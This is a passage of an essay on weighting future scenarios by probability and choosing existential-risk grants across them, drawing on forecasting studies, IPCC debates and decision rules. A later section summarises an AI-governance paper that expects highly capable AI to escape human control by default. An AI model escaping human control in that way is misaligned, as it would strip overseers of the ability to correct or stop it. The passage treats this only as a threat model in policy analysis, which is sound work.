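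It is less clear how much the exercises harmed accuracy. *Mind Wide Open* reports that experts raised their estimates for events that did not happen. LeCompte calls the evidence of reduced accuracy limited, which seems the safer reading because two subjects offer few outcomes to score. The excess over 100 per cent is an error regardless of what happened later.

Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total to 100 per cent but would not correct the individual estimates, because the exercise inflates some more than others. Suppose an expert begins with an 80 per cent chance that Canada stays united and a 20 per cent chance that it breaks up. After the exercise, the expert still gives unity 80 per cent but gives three kinds of break-up 26 per cent each, for a total of 158 per cent. Dividing by 1.58 lowers unity to 51 per cent, so the expert now thinks a break-up is about as likely as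 not, despite having learned nothing new about Canada.

People who use scenarios for existential-risk work should be worried by these results. They are often open-minded specialists and spend much of their time imagining drastic change, so they resemble the people the exercises misled most.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a later experiment whose results were more favorable to scenarios. Volunteers forecast world events in a competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, which began in September 2011, the researchers randomly assigned them to receive scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

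Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and watch for errors such as overconfidence. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Their scale runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives 90 per cent to an event scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not.

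| First-year forecasters | Forecasts in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

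Over the whole year, people with scenario training forecast better than people with no training, and people with probability training did better still. Scenario training seems to have helped most in the first week, when people were still working out what might happen. By the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than teams with no training. For the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept probability training and dropped scenario training.

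Tetlock worked on both studies, but their results may differ because the course warned people about the errors he had found. It told them not to overpredict change or give competing outcomes probabilities that total more than 100 per cent. This suggests that scenarios can help forecasters who also check that their probabilities add up. But the questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and nobody has run a similar trial on questions about the next century.

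### How one study slid from scenario to forecast

A scenario report can itself lead readers to mistake its scenarios for forecasts. *Global Governance 2025*, by the US National Intelligence Council and the EU Institute for Security Studies, introduces its four scenarios as fictional illustrations of what could happen over fifteen years, but then ranks them by likelihood. It calls "Barely keeping afloat" "the most likely one over the next several years", and describes the new concert of powers as less likely in the immediate future than either that scenario or "Fragmentation". "Conflict trumps cooperation" is "among the least likely", though the report does not dismiss it.

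This ranking is hard to use. If the four scenarios cover every possibility, the most likely one must have a probability of at least 25 per cent, but that probability could be 30 per cent or 90. The ranking also covers "several years" and "the immediate future", whereas the scenarios run for fifteen years. A reader planning for 2025 could easily mistake it for a ranking of worlds in 2025.

It is also unclear what "most likely" describes. The invented blog for "Barely keeping afloat" includes the Iranian bargain, the clash between China and Vietnam, the failed Security Council reform, an Indian denunciation of China, and Russia opening up to get Western technology for Arctic oil. If these events were independent and each had an even chance, all five would happen about 3 per cent of the time. The drafters must have meant that the general condition of unreformed institutions and no overwhelming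 crisis was likely, but readers remember the blog.

Anyone who wants to give a scenario a probability should first replace the story with a definition of the condition it illustrates. "Muddling through" could mean that in 2045 the Security Council's five permanent members still belong to the United Nations and still have their vetoes, and that no two of them have fought a war with each other since 2026. People will disagree about whether this definition captures the idea, but an analyst can estimate the probability that it will be met, and somebody can later check whether it was.

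### The climate scenarios of 2000

Climate researchers have argued longer than anyone else about whether to give scenarios probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions over the twenty-first century. The researchers who produced them, using six computer models, refused to say which were more likely. According to *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004), they held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios and that the full range was the best description of the uncertainty.

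Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who had co-written the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, objected that people who used the scenarios would then invent their own probabilities. An official deciding how high to build sea walls needs a view about which emissions are likely. If the experts give no probabilities, the official will guess, perhaps by treating all 40 scenarios as equally likely or picking one in the middle. Others who wanted the IPCC to publish probabilities added that such guesses would be politically motivated.

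Both sides had a point. Emissions depend on what governments and consumers decide, and those decisions may respond to the scenarios themselves, so probabilities are hard to assign. But when the experts gave none, people who knew less guessed instead.

Lempert and colleagues, including Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the 2000 scenarios, looked for a middle way. They described the usual procedure as "predict-then-act", in which experts agree on probabilities and analysts use them to rank policies. This works well for narrow problems with plenty of data, but badly under what they call deep uncertainty, when people do not know or cannot agree on how the system behaves, how likely the inputs are, or what outcomes they value. Experts then tend to produce probability distributions that are too narrow, and officials believe whichever expert shares their politics.

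Their alternative starts with the policies. Analysts test each one against many possible futures, find those in which it does badly, and look for cheap ways to protect it. They consider probability only after this, when they ask how likely the bad futures would have to be for a different policy to be the better choice.

The foundation could use the same approach. Suppose a grant for treaty institutions achieves 10 units of good under integration and nothing otherwise, while food reserves achieve 1 unit in every scenario. The treaty grant is better only if the chance of integration is above 10 per cent. The directors may never agree whether that chance is 3 or 7 per cent, but they do not need to, because food reserves are the better grant at either figure.

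Lempert and colleagues accept that the approach is in many respects more subjective, because someone has to choose the models, the range of futures and the policies to compare. If nobody includes a dangerous future, the analysis will not show which policies would fail in it. The advantage is that people using the approach are meant to look for surprises, whereas experts who have to produce a single probability distribution are under pressure to make it look precise.

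Probabilities are also less useful when experts hedge them. Kandlikar and colleagues criticised a proposal that the IPCC state how likely something is and, separately, how confident it is in that statement. If a forecaster says rain is 99 per cent likely but has very low confidence in the figure, a listener cannot tell whether to take an umbrella. A forecaster who knows little should give a less extreme figure or a wide range. They also criticised a chart in which the IPCC gave ranges for the different influences on climate but said the ranges had "no statistical basis", which left readers unable to use them in a calculation.

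### An attempt to supply the missing probabilities

Twenty-five years after the IPCC's scenarios, Rebonato and colleagues at the EDHEC Climate Institute tried to assign probabilities to climate scenarios, which had lacked them, mainly to help investors. An asset's price depends on the probability-weighted average of its future earnings, so investors cannot price climate damage without some idea of how likely it is. Ordinary financial scenarios often lack probabilities too, but their users can consult decades or even centuries of market history. There is no comparable history for climate change or world integration.

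The largest unknown was how hard governments would try to cut emissions. Rebonato and colleagues estimated this in two ways. The first was based on the carbon taxes economists recommend. Richard Tol had surveyed 5,905 estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by emitting one more tonne and therefore the ideal carbon tax. Some were absurd, including one that implied a tax far larger than the world's output. Rebonato and colleagues gave less weight to any tax that would cost more than the world spends on health care, and none to taxes above total world output.

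The remaining estimates averaged about $157 a tonne, but governments have ignored such advice for decades. The researchers therefore shifted the distribution down until its average matched the carbon price governments actually impose, which they put at $50 to $70 after allowing for wider coverage in future. They converted each price into a speed of emission cuts and ran those speeds through a model of the climate and the economy.

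The second method did not use the economists' input. It kept the limits on what governments could afford and the current carbon price, then chose the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes as little as possible beyond these facts.

The two methods gave similar results. Median warming by 2100 was about 2.75°C, the chance of more than 3°C was 35 to 40 per cent, and the chance of staying within 1.5°C was at most a few per cent. The journal version, *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2026), gives a slightly higher median of 2.8 to 2.9°C. The results changed little when the researchers halved or nearly doubled the assumed carbon price.

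The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because both use the same carbon price, similar limits and the same model of the climate and economy. If today's price is a poor guide to what governments will do in 2070, both methods will be wrong in the same direction.

Maximum entropy has the same weakness as equal weights, because the result depends on which quantity the analyst applies it to. Suppose an analyst knows only that states would need between 20 and 100 years to build binding world institutions. If every duration in that range is equally likely, there is a 25 per cent chance that they finish within 40 years. But the same range implies an average speed of between 1 and 5 per cent of the work per year, and if every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance is 62.5 per cent.

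Global governance has no single measure, like the carbon price, of how much governments are doing, and no physical model that turns such a measure into an outcome. An analyst who copied the method would have to invent both. But the correction for the gap between advice and action would be worth copying. Experts on global governance often describe the institutions that states ought to build, and an analyst who treats their proposals as forecasts is likely to overestimate integration.

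### Whether forecasters can see a century ahead

Good forecasters may be able to supply weights even if stories and formulas cannot. The best long-range evidence comes from questions that Tetlock put to small groups of specialists and other professionals in 1988 and 1997, and that could not be fully scored until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Participants estimated the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that particular borders would change.

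| | Spread of nuclear weapons | Border changes and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average error | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-specialists' average error | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The errors are Brier scores on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Specialists on nuclear weapons clearly beat both other forecasters and a formula that used the actual frequency of such changes over the forecast period. Specialists on borders did no better than non-specialists, and errors on borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors on nuclear weapons when forecasts reached further ahead.

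So some features of world politics are partly predictable over 25 years. But the study had only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered quickly on a crude scale that made them round near-zero chances down to zero. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly and have known warning signs. Tetlock and colleagues also found that the specialists' advantage depended on how history happened to turn out. It would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb by 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

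Predicting integration is probably more like predicting borders than predicting nuclear programmes, because integration depends on political choices rather than visible equipment such as reactors. Integration is also harder to predict than either. No group of states that includes rival great powers has ever integrated in the relevant sense, so forecasters have no past rate to start from.

People can also miscalculate risk when they forecast for a whole century. A constant 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year comes to 63 per cent over a hundred years, but some people add the yearly figures and get 100 per cent, while others treat the century as a single year and answer 1 per cent. The 1997 group estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within a hundred years, but nobody can fully score those answers until 2097.

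The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, was a more ambitious attempt. It brought together specialists in dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war with "superforecasters", people who had been among the most accurate in earlier tournaments (the top 2 per cent in the one Mellers and colleagues describe). Participants forecast catastrophes up to 2100, explained their reasoning and spent months trying to persuade each other, but this hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups. At the end, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at about 1 per cent.

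The superforecasters' record of success is a weak reason to side with them, because they earned it mostly on questions that closed within months, and nobody has a record on extinction. The specialists should not be dismissed just because people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it. Tetlock and colleagues expected that kind of exaggeration from their nuclear specialists and did not find it. Everyone overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists did so less than the others.

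Averaging the two medians would give 3.5 per cent, which the typical member of neither group believes. It would also hide the most useful result: capable people with the same evidence and plenty of time can differ sixfold on the probability of a clearly defined event. "Integration" and "fragmentation" are much less clearly defined, so a panel's probabilities for them would deserve even less trust.

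### Four workable options

The foundation can express likelihood without claiming to know more than it does. It could give probability ranges, estimate conditional probabilities, reserve some probability for futures outside the set, or combine these. It could also decline to assign probabilities.

Probability ranges suit the near set of scenarios, which covers about twenty years. The foundation might give integration 1 to 10 per cent, fragmentation 25 to 55 per cent and muddling through 30 to 65 per cent, then repeat its calculations at both ends of each range. It should say what a range means, for example that most of the people it consulted gave a figure inside it, to avoid the problem readers had with the IPCC's chart. Disagreement about a probability matters only if the best project changes between the ends of its range, and the foundation then knows which disagreement to investigate.

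People may trust a consensus range more than they should. Kandlikar and colleagues review research which found that people trust experts who agree on something vague more than experts who give precise but differing answers. The foundation should therefore publish the individual estimates alongside the range.

Researchers can estimate the chance of an event within a scenario without estimating how likely the scenario is. An example of such a conditional probability is the chance of a war between nuclear powers by 2045 if the world has split into rival blocs. Military historians and other specialists know something about this, even if they know nothing useful about whether the blocs will form. But readers may forget the "if". Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first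 judgement then inflates the second. Writing out the multiplication helps readers keep the two apart. If there is a 40 per cent chance that blocs form, and a 10 per cent chance of war if they do, the chance of both is 4 per cent.

Forecasters can also supply conditional estimates for nearer events that would lead towards one scenario or another. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes a similar approach that combines scenario planning with probabilistic forecasts of possible events. Forecasts of nearer events cannot show which world will exist in 2126, but people can score them within a few years and learn whose judgement to trust on similar questions.

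An explicit "none of these" category accounts for futures that the scenarios leave out. If 20 per cent of the probability belongs there and the analyst ignores it, every listed scenario gets a quarter more weight than it should. Because people underestimate the probability of catch-all categories, the foundation should set this one's probability before anyone reads the scenarios, while the named futures are still as vague as the unnamed ones. Since nobody can say how a project would perform in an undescribed future, the foundation could assume first that such futures are as dangerous as its worst scenario and then that they are as safe as its best, and see whether its decision changes.

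It is reasonable not to weight the scenarios when they are meant only to widen people's thinking, or when one project is better than the others in every scenario. It is also reasonable for the far set, whose conditions might last for centuries, because any figure would be little more than a guess and readers would take it for a finding. But a decision can imply a weight that nobody wrote down. In the example of the treaty grant and the food reserves, a foundation that chose the grant would be acting as if integration had at least a 10 per cent chance. Its directors should know this before they vote, so that anyone who thinks the chance is nearer 2 per cent can object.

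## Comparing projects across scenarios

Suppose the foundation can afford one of three projects: a body that verifies treaties on dangerous technologies, reserves of food and shelter, or safety research that engineers in every country can share. The invented figures below show how many percentage points each would cut from this century's existential risk for the same money.

| Project | Integration | Muddling through | Fragmentation |
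|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty verification body | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Food and shelter reserves | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared safety research | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The figures differ because some projects depend more than others on cooperation between the great powers. No project has the highest figure in every column, so the directors need a rule for choosing among them.

### Expected value

The expected value of a project is its average result, with each scenario counted in proportion to its probability. Let *w* be the weight on integration, and let the remaining weight divide 5 to 3 between muddling through and fragmentation. The expected number of points removed is then:

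- 0.625 + 2.375*w* for the verification body;
- 1.375 − 0.375*w* for the reserves;
- 1.3125 + 0.6875*w* for safety research.

Reserves are the best choice if the weight on integration is below about 6 per cent, safety research is best between about 6 and 41 per cent, and the verification body is best above that.

The main argument for expected value is consistency. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, review theorems on this, starting with Leonard Savage's in 1954. These theorems show that anyone whose choices meet certain reasonable conditions must act as if they had assigned probabilities and were maximising expected utility, which is expected value measured by how much they care about each outcome. A rule that doesn't use probabilities will therefore break one of those conditions in some situation.

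The theorems do not determine which probabilities to use. The philosopher John Broome recommends making a best guess and relying on it. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes the usual worry about this advice, which is that a policy that looks best on one guess may be disastrous on others that fit the evidence equally well. In the example, a director who gave integration a 50 per cent chance would choose the verification body. If the right figure were 5 per cent, that project would remove only 0.74 points on average, while reserves would remove 1.36.

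The directors could rule out the verification body, on this measure, without agreeing on exact probabilities. The previous section suggested ranges of 1 to 10 per cent for integration, 25 to 55 for fragmentation and 30 to 65 for muddling through. Anywhere within those ranges, the verification body removes at most 0.95 points on average, while reserves remove at least 1.25 and safety research at least 1.23. The choice between reserves and safety research would depend mainly on the probability of fragmentation. With integration at 5 per cent, reserves are better if fragmentation is above 35 per cent.

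### Rules that use no probabilities

A cautious foundation could choose the project with the best worst case. Reserves and safety research tie under this rule, each with a worst result of 1, while the verification body's worst result is 0. According to Anderson and Zachary, public planners like such rules partly because a fixed procedure protects them from accusations of favouritism.

The rule's weakness is that one bad scenario can determine the choice. Suppose the directors compare projects by the risk that remains, not the risk removed, and start from the earlier example's figures of 15 per cent under integration, 10 under muddling through and 20 under fragmentation. Fragmentation is then the worst case for every project, with 20 per cent risk remaining after the verification body, 18 after reserves and 19 after safety research. The rule then favours reserves, and the other two scenarios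 have no effect. It would still favour reserves if they were ahead by only a hundredth of a percentage point under fragmentation and far behind in the other two scenarios.

Savage proposed a rule in 1951 that avoids this. A project's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and that of the best project for that scenario. The foundation finds each project's largest regret across the scenarios and chooses the project whose largest regret is smallest.

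| Project | Integration | Muddling through | Fragmentation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty verification body | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Food and shelter reserves | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Shared safety research | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Safety research ranks first under the regret rule because it is never far behind the best project in any scenario. The rule compares projects only within each scenario, so a terrible future affects the choice only if the projects perform differently in it. Anderson and Zachary compared the regret rule with the best-worst-case rule on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 under the regret rule and 0.343 under the best-worst-case rule. This advantage is small and may not carry over to real decisions, where costs are not random.

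If results are proportional to spending, splitting the money equally between the verification body and reserves removes 2 points under integration, 1 under muddling through and 1 under fragmentation. Safety research does equally well under integration and fragmentation, and better under muddling through. Splitting the money becomes more attractive if the first million spent on each project achieves more than the tenth.

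One defect of the regret rule is that a project nobody chooses can change the winner. Suppose someone proposes sealed refuges that would remove 4 points under fragmentation and none in the other scenarios. The refuges would become the best project under fragmentation, which would raise the largest regret to 4 for the verification body and 3 for safety research but leave it at 2 for reserves. The refuges' own largest regret would be 3. The foundation would switch from safety research to reserves because of a proposal it rejected. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit this, and so could organisations applying for grants.

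Both rules also depend heavily on which scenarios the analyst includes, because they give a future with one chance in a thousand as much weight as one with an even chance. When a decision consists of setting *n* amounts, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer. A foundation dividing a fixed budget among three projects sets only two amounts, since the third is whatever is left. Of the eleven scenarios in the repaired set (five combinations, each with dangerous technology held by few or by many, and a future after collapse), at most three would determine how it spent the money. The directors would therefore still have to settle which scenarios to include, even though they could avoid arguing about probabilities.

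A compromise is to allow some probabilities and exclude others. For example, the analyst might require that an extreme version of a scenario be less likely than the ordinary version. The foundation then calculates each project's expected value under the least favourable probabilities allowed, and chooses the project with the highest result. With the ranges above, reserves score higher, by 1.25 points to 1.23, but the difference is too small to be a reason for choosing them.

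### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

In robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. The climate researchers who proposed testing policies before arguing about probabilities were recommending the same approach.

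*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) sets out the steps. The people responsible for a decision agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure of. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, then use statistics to find the few conditions that separate a plan's successes from its failures. The group either changes the plan to deal with those conditions and tests it again, or decides that protecting against them costs too much.

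In 2005 a water agency in southern California planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75 per cent and of recycled water by 600 per cent by 2030. The agency did not consider climate change in the plan. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure if costs, including the cost of shortages, were at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 of the futures. It failed only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, the share of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected.

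The agency did not have to decide how likely this combination was. If it kept the same first steps but compared supply with demand every five years and corrected any large gap, failures fell to about 30. The version it chose, which also did more recycling and storage early on, failed in 25.

The method can also show that a conclusion depends on a single assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 factors and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would cover. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would cover none, but the guarantee saved money at almost any other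 level of compensation.

The foundation has no model of world politics as good as a model of a water system, but it can ask the same question about its table. Safety research removes a point of risk under fragmentation only if engineers in rival blocs use the results. If they don't, its figure there falls to 0 and its largest regret rises to 2, the same as the other projects'. It is then no longer the best choice at any weight on integration, provided the remaining weight is still split 5 to 3. Reserves are best when the weight on integration is below about 27 per cent, and the verification body is best above that. Before funding the research, the directors should find out whether rivals would use it and what could make this more likely, such as open publication or work on problems that every developer has.

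People who use robust decision making often look for a robust option, meaning a project that does acceptably well in all or most of the scenarios considered. Mogensen and Thorstad raise two problems with this. The first is that counting futures may implicitly reintroduce probabilities. An analyst who calls a plan bad because it fails in 120 of 200 futures gives each future equal weight, and a different sample of futures would give a different count. They think this objection is hard to answer when analysts count possible futures, since exactly one of them will happen. It may be easier to answer when analysts count sets of probabilities, if the evidence does not make any one set correct.

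Their other concern is what "acceptably well" means. Analysts usually define it by regret, so adding an option can again change which project wins. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, partly because whether an outcome is catastrophic doesn't depend on the alternatives. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable, it would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. If the threshold were removing at least one point in every scenario, reserves and safety research would meet it and the verification body would not, whether or not anyone proposed refuges.

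However, a threshold for points removed does not limit the total risk of catastrophe. If the foundation required total risk this century to be below 10 per cent, every project would succeed under muddling through and none would succeed in the other scenarios. A limit based on what people really want to avoid may be impossible for any single grant to meet.

### Counting points or counting centuries

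So far, a point of risk has counted the same in every scenario. Anyone who cares about the length of humanity's future would count it differently, because surviving this century is worth more when later centuries are safe. In the earlier example, removing one point was worth 8.51 centuries under integration, 0.10 under muddling through and 0.05 under fragmentation. Multiplying the table by these values gives the following results, in centuries:

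| Project | Integration | Muddling through | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty verification body | 25.5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Food and shelter reserves | 8.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shared safety research | 17.0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The verification body now has the highest expected value if integration's weight is above about 0.6 per cent, compared with 41 per cent before. Safety research has the highest value below that threshold, and reserves never do. The projects remove as much risk as before, but a point of risk removed under integration now counts 170 times as much as one removed under fragmentation.

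The other rules change their answers too:

| Rule | Best project in points | Best project in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with integration at 5% | Reserves, narrowly | Verification body |
| Best worst case | Reserves and research tie | Reserves |
| Smallest maximum regret | Safety research | Verification body |

When regret is measured in centuries, the regret rule depends almost entirely on how safe an integrated world would eventually become, although the rule is supposed to spare the foundation from guessing probabilities. If integration's final risk were 1 per cent per century instead of 0.1, the foundation would have to give integration a weight of about 5.5 per cent for the verification body to have the higher expected value. That is nearly ten times the earlier figure, and a foundation that gave integration 5 per cent would choose safety research instead.

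Points suit someone who mainly wants to protect people alive this century from an existential catastrophe, while centuries suit someone who counts all future lives equally and trusts the estimates of later risk. Directors who disagree about which measure to use can look for a project that does fairly well on both. At 5 per cent integration, safety research achieves 99 per cent of the best expected value in points and 72 per cent of the best in centuries. The verification body achieves only 55 per cent in points, and reserves achieve only 39 per cent in centuries.

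### Changing the scenario, lowering the risk, keeping options open

The table covers only work that lowers risk within a scenario. Some projects also affect which scenario occurs. Anderson and Zachary do not analyse these effects, but they note that a decision can make the future that suits it more likely, as when a country builds pipes for hydrogen and households then adopt hydrogen heating. Similarly, a verification body that worked well for one technology might make governments more willing to accept inspectors for others.

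Even a small effect of this kind can outweigh the rest of a project's value. In the earlier example, moving one percentage point of probability from muddling through to integration was worth about 7 centuries. With integration at 5 per cent, the risk removed by the verification body is worth about 1.3 centuries. Raising the chance of integration by a fifth of a percentage point would therefore double the body's value. Nobody could measure an effect that small, so an enthusiast could easily claim one.

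Measured in percentage points of this century's risk, the same shift is slightly harmful. In the example, that risk is five points higher under integration than under muddling through, so moving one percentage point of probability from muddling through to integration raises it by 0.05 points. People may disagree about whether to promote world institutions only because they disagree about how much the distant future counts.

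Work within a scenario can also change the scenario by accident. For example, a rival might see a large shelter programme as preparation for surviving a nuclear war, especially if the government building the shelters also has a powerful nuclear force. An analyst should estimate this effect separately, because the estimate of risk removed will not include it.

Other work lets the foundation choose a project later. With a 5 per cent probability of integration, the best choice today has an expected result of 1.36 points. If the foundation could wait until it knew which scenario had arrived, and then fund the best project for that scenario, the expected result would be 1.75 points. Waiting would be worthwhile if the delay reduced a project's effect by less than about 23 per cent.

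In practice the delay may do much more harm. Reserves are useless if a war begins before anyone fills them, and governments that have stopped speaking to each other will not help to design an inspectorate. It may be better to spend a little now to keep an option open, for instance by training inspectors or maintaining draft agreements. In a table of risk removed, this work would score close to zero, because it removes risk only if somebody uses the option.

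### Katzke's case for scenario planning

In an essay for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies strategies for reducing AI risk, Katzke argues that people working on AI governance should test their strategies against several possible futures because neither experts nor forecasters predict AI well. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the prediction platform Metaculus, the combined forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Katzke presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. If a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, it is worth forecasting the features that distinguish the two groups.

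The method begins with strategic parameters, a term Katzke borrows from Matthijs Maas for features of the world that largely determine which strategies are suitable. Two examples are how soon very capable AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Giving each three values produces a grid of nine scenarios. Testing each parameter alone would miss how they combine. For instance, slower development may look better in general, but some people would prefer the benefits sooner if safety turned out to be easy.

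Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law shows the difficulty of comparing across scenarios. The study's parameters could combine in 486 ways, too many to examine by hand, so Hua and Belfield mostly tested the law against one parameter at a time.

One organisation may be able to change a parameter that is fixed for another. The foundation has to take relations between the great powers largely as given, while a foreign ministry can try to improve them. The two could use the same scenarios and reasonably choose different kinds of work.

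Katzke proposes using threat models and theories of victory to judge a strategy within each scenario. A threat model describes an existential catastrophe and the events that lead directly to it, while a theory of victory describes how humanity avoids one. Threat models are hard to use because a smaller disaster can raise or lower existential risk. For example, misinformation spread by AI could weaken a society's response to other dangers, but an AI accident could frighten governments into acting.

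A theory of victory gives planners a target, which is easier to design for than a list of outcomes to avoid. Katzke suggests that it should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. Risk must keep falling for a theory to be sustainable, because even a small constant risk adds up over time. An unsustainable theory may still be worth pursuing if it allows time to find a sustainable one.

This method helps find gaps in a plan. The foundation's verification body, for example, has a clear threat model (states secretly building something dangerous), but it still needs an account of what happens after an inspector finds a violation. The method does not provide a rule for choosing between a strategy that succeeds in three scenarios and one that succeeds in the two most likely, so the directors would still need one of the rules above.

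### Sorting AI research by scenario

A much more detailed use of the method comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on extinction risk from AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list about 400 research questions and sort them by four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- Off Switch and Halt: states build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them to impose a moratorium that could last decades.
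- US National Project: the American government races to build superintelligent AI and control its development worldwide.
- Light-Touch: companies carry on with little government intervention.
- Threat of Sabotage: great powers slow each other's progress by threatening to disrupt it.

The Off Switch is integration on a single subject, and Light-Touch resembles muddling through. The US National Project is an attempt at an imposed singleton, while Threat of Sabotage is a fragmented world that deterrence keeps in check. Barnett and Scher rate the four dangers that concern them in each:

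| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They favour Off Switch and Halt and call the other three reckless, mainly because they expect AI far more capable than people to escape human control by default. They think learning to prevent this may take decades, and a race would not leave enough time. They also doubt that Light-Touch can last, because governments will not leave companies in sole charge of such militarily important technology. Threat of Sabotage is stable only while each side can see the other's projects and disrupt them in time.

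On these ratings, Off Switch and Halt is at least as good as every alternative in every column, so the choice of rule makes no difference. But a foundation can only fund work that might bring a scenario about or help if it arrives, and extra money may achieve little in the safest scenario. Barnett and Scher recognise this and reason about expected value without assigning numbers. They say their focus reflects both how likely the scenarios are and how much they think work in each would reduce risk.

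A critic could object that the ratings assume a Halt that works. If some states joined a Halt and others secretly broke it, the risk of losing control might be high, as might the risk of war if members tried to enforce it. A fair comparison would cover attempts at each scenario, including failed ones. A critic might also think that safety is easier to achieve than Barnett and Scher assume, which would lower the ratings in the first column for the US National Project and Light-Touch and make delaying AI's benefits a greater loss. Barnett and Scher list this among their main disagreements with others, along with whether a long Halt is politically and technically feasible.

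Another possible reply is that even good prevention will sometimes fail. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if harm occurs. Mengesha accepts that prevention still dominates expected value calculations for existential risk, but thinks additional effort may achieve more if it goes to response. Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. They could forfeit a bond if they failed to act. Such a register would be useful in a Light-Touch world, where an Off Switch might never gain enough support.

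The best answer to these critics is that Barnett and Scher ask governments to preserve the option of a Halt, not to begin one now. This requires less agreement, because people who think AI is probably safe can still want a means of stopping it in case they are wrong. But a government could abuse the power to shut down AI everywhere, a risk that Barnett and Scher acknowledge and hope to limit through careful design and enforcement by several states.

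Funders who reject the preference for a Halt can still use the list. Barnett and Scher mark the scenarios in which each of their most important questions would help. Several questions are useful in all four scenarios, including how much computing power the most advanced AI will need, how to keep the techniques behind it from being stolen, and how companies and governments should respond to an AI emergency. Others depend much more on the scenario, such as how an American project could bring in rival developers. A foundation that cannot decide which future is most likely could begin with the shared questions, but it should check that answering each one would change what somebody does in every scenario.

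## Checking scenarios against events

Once the foundation has chosen its projects, it needs a way to notice that the world has changed. It can use signposts, which are observable events, named in advance, that would show the world moving towards one scenario. Signposts make it harder for people to fit the news to the story they already favour. That can easily happen if they just reread the scenarios every year and ask which one the news resembles, since almost every year brings some cooperation and some conflict, and people tend to notice whatever fits their view.

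### Writing a signpost

A signpost has to be clear enough that nobody can argue afterwards about whether it happened. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, apply a "clairvoyance test", which requires that a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what it means. "Will the great powers get on better?" is too vague to pass, but a forecaster could ask instead, "On 31 December 2030, will a treaty be in force that limits American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and lets each side inspect the other's bases?"

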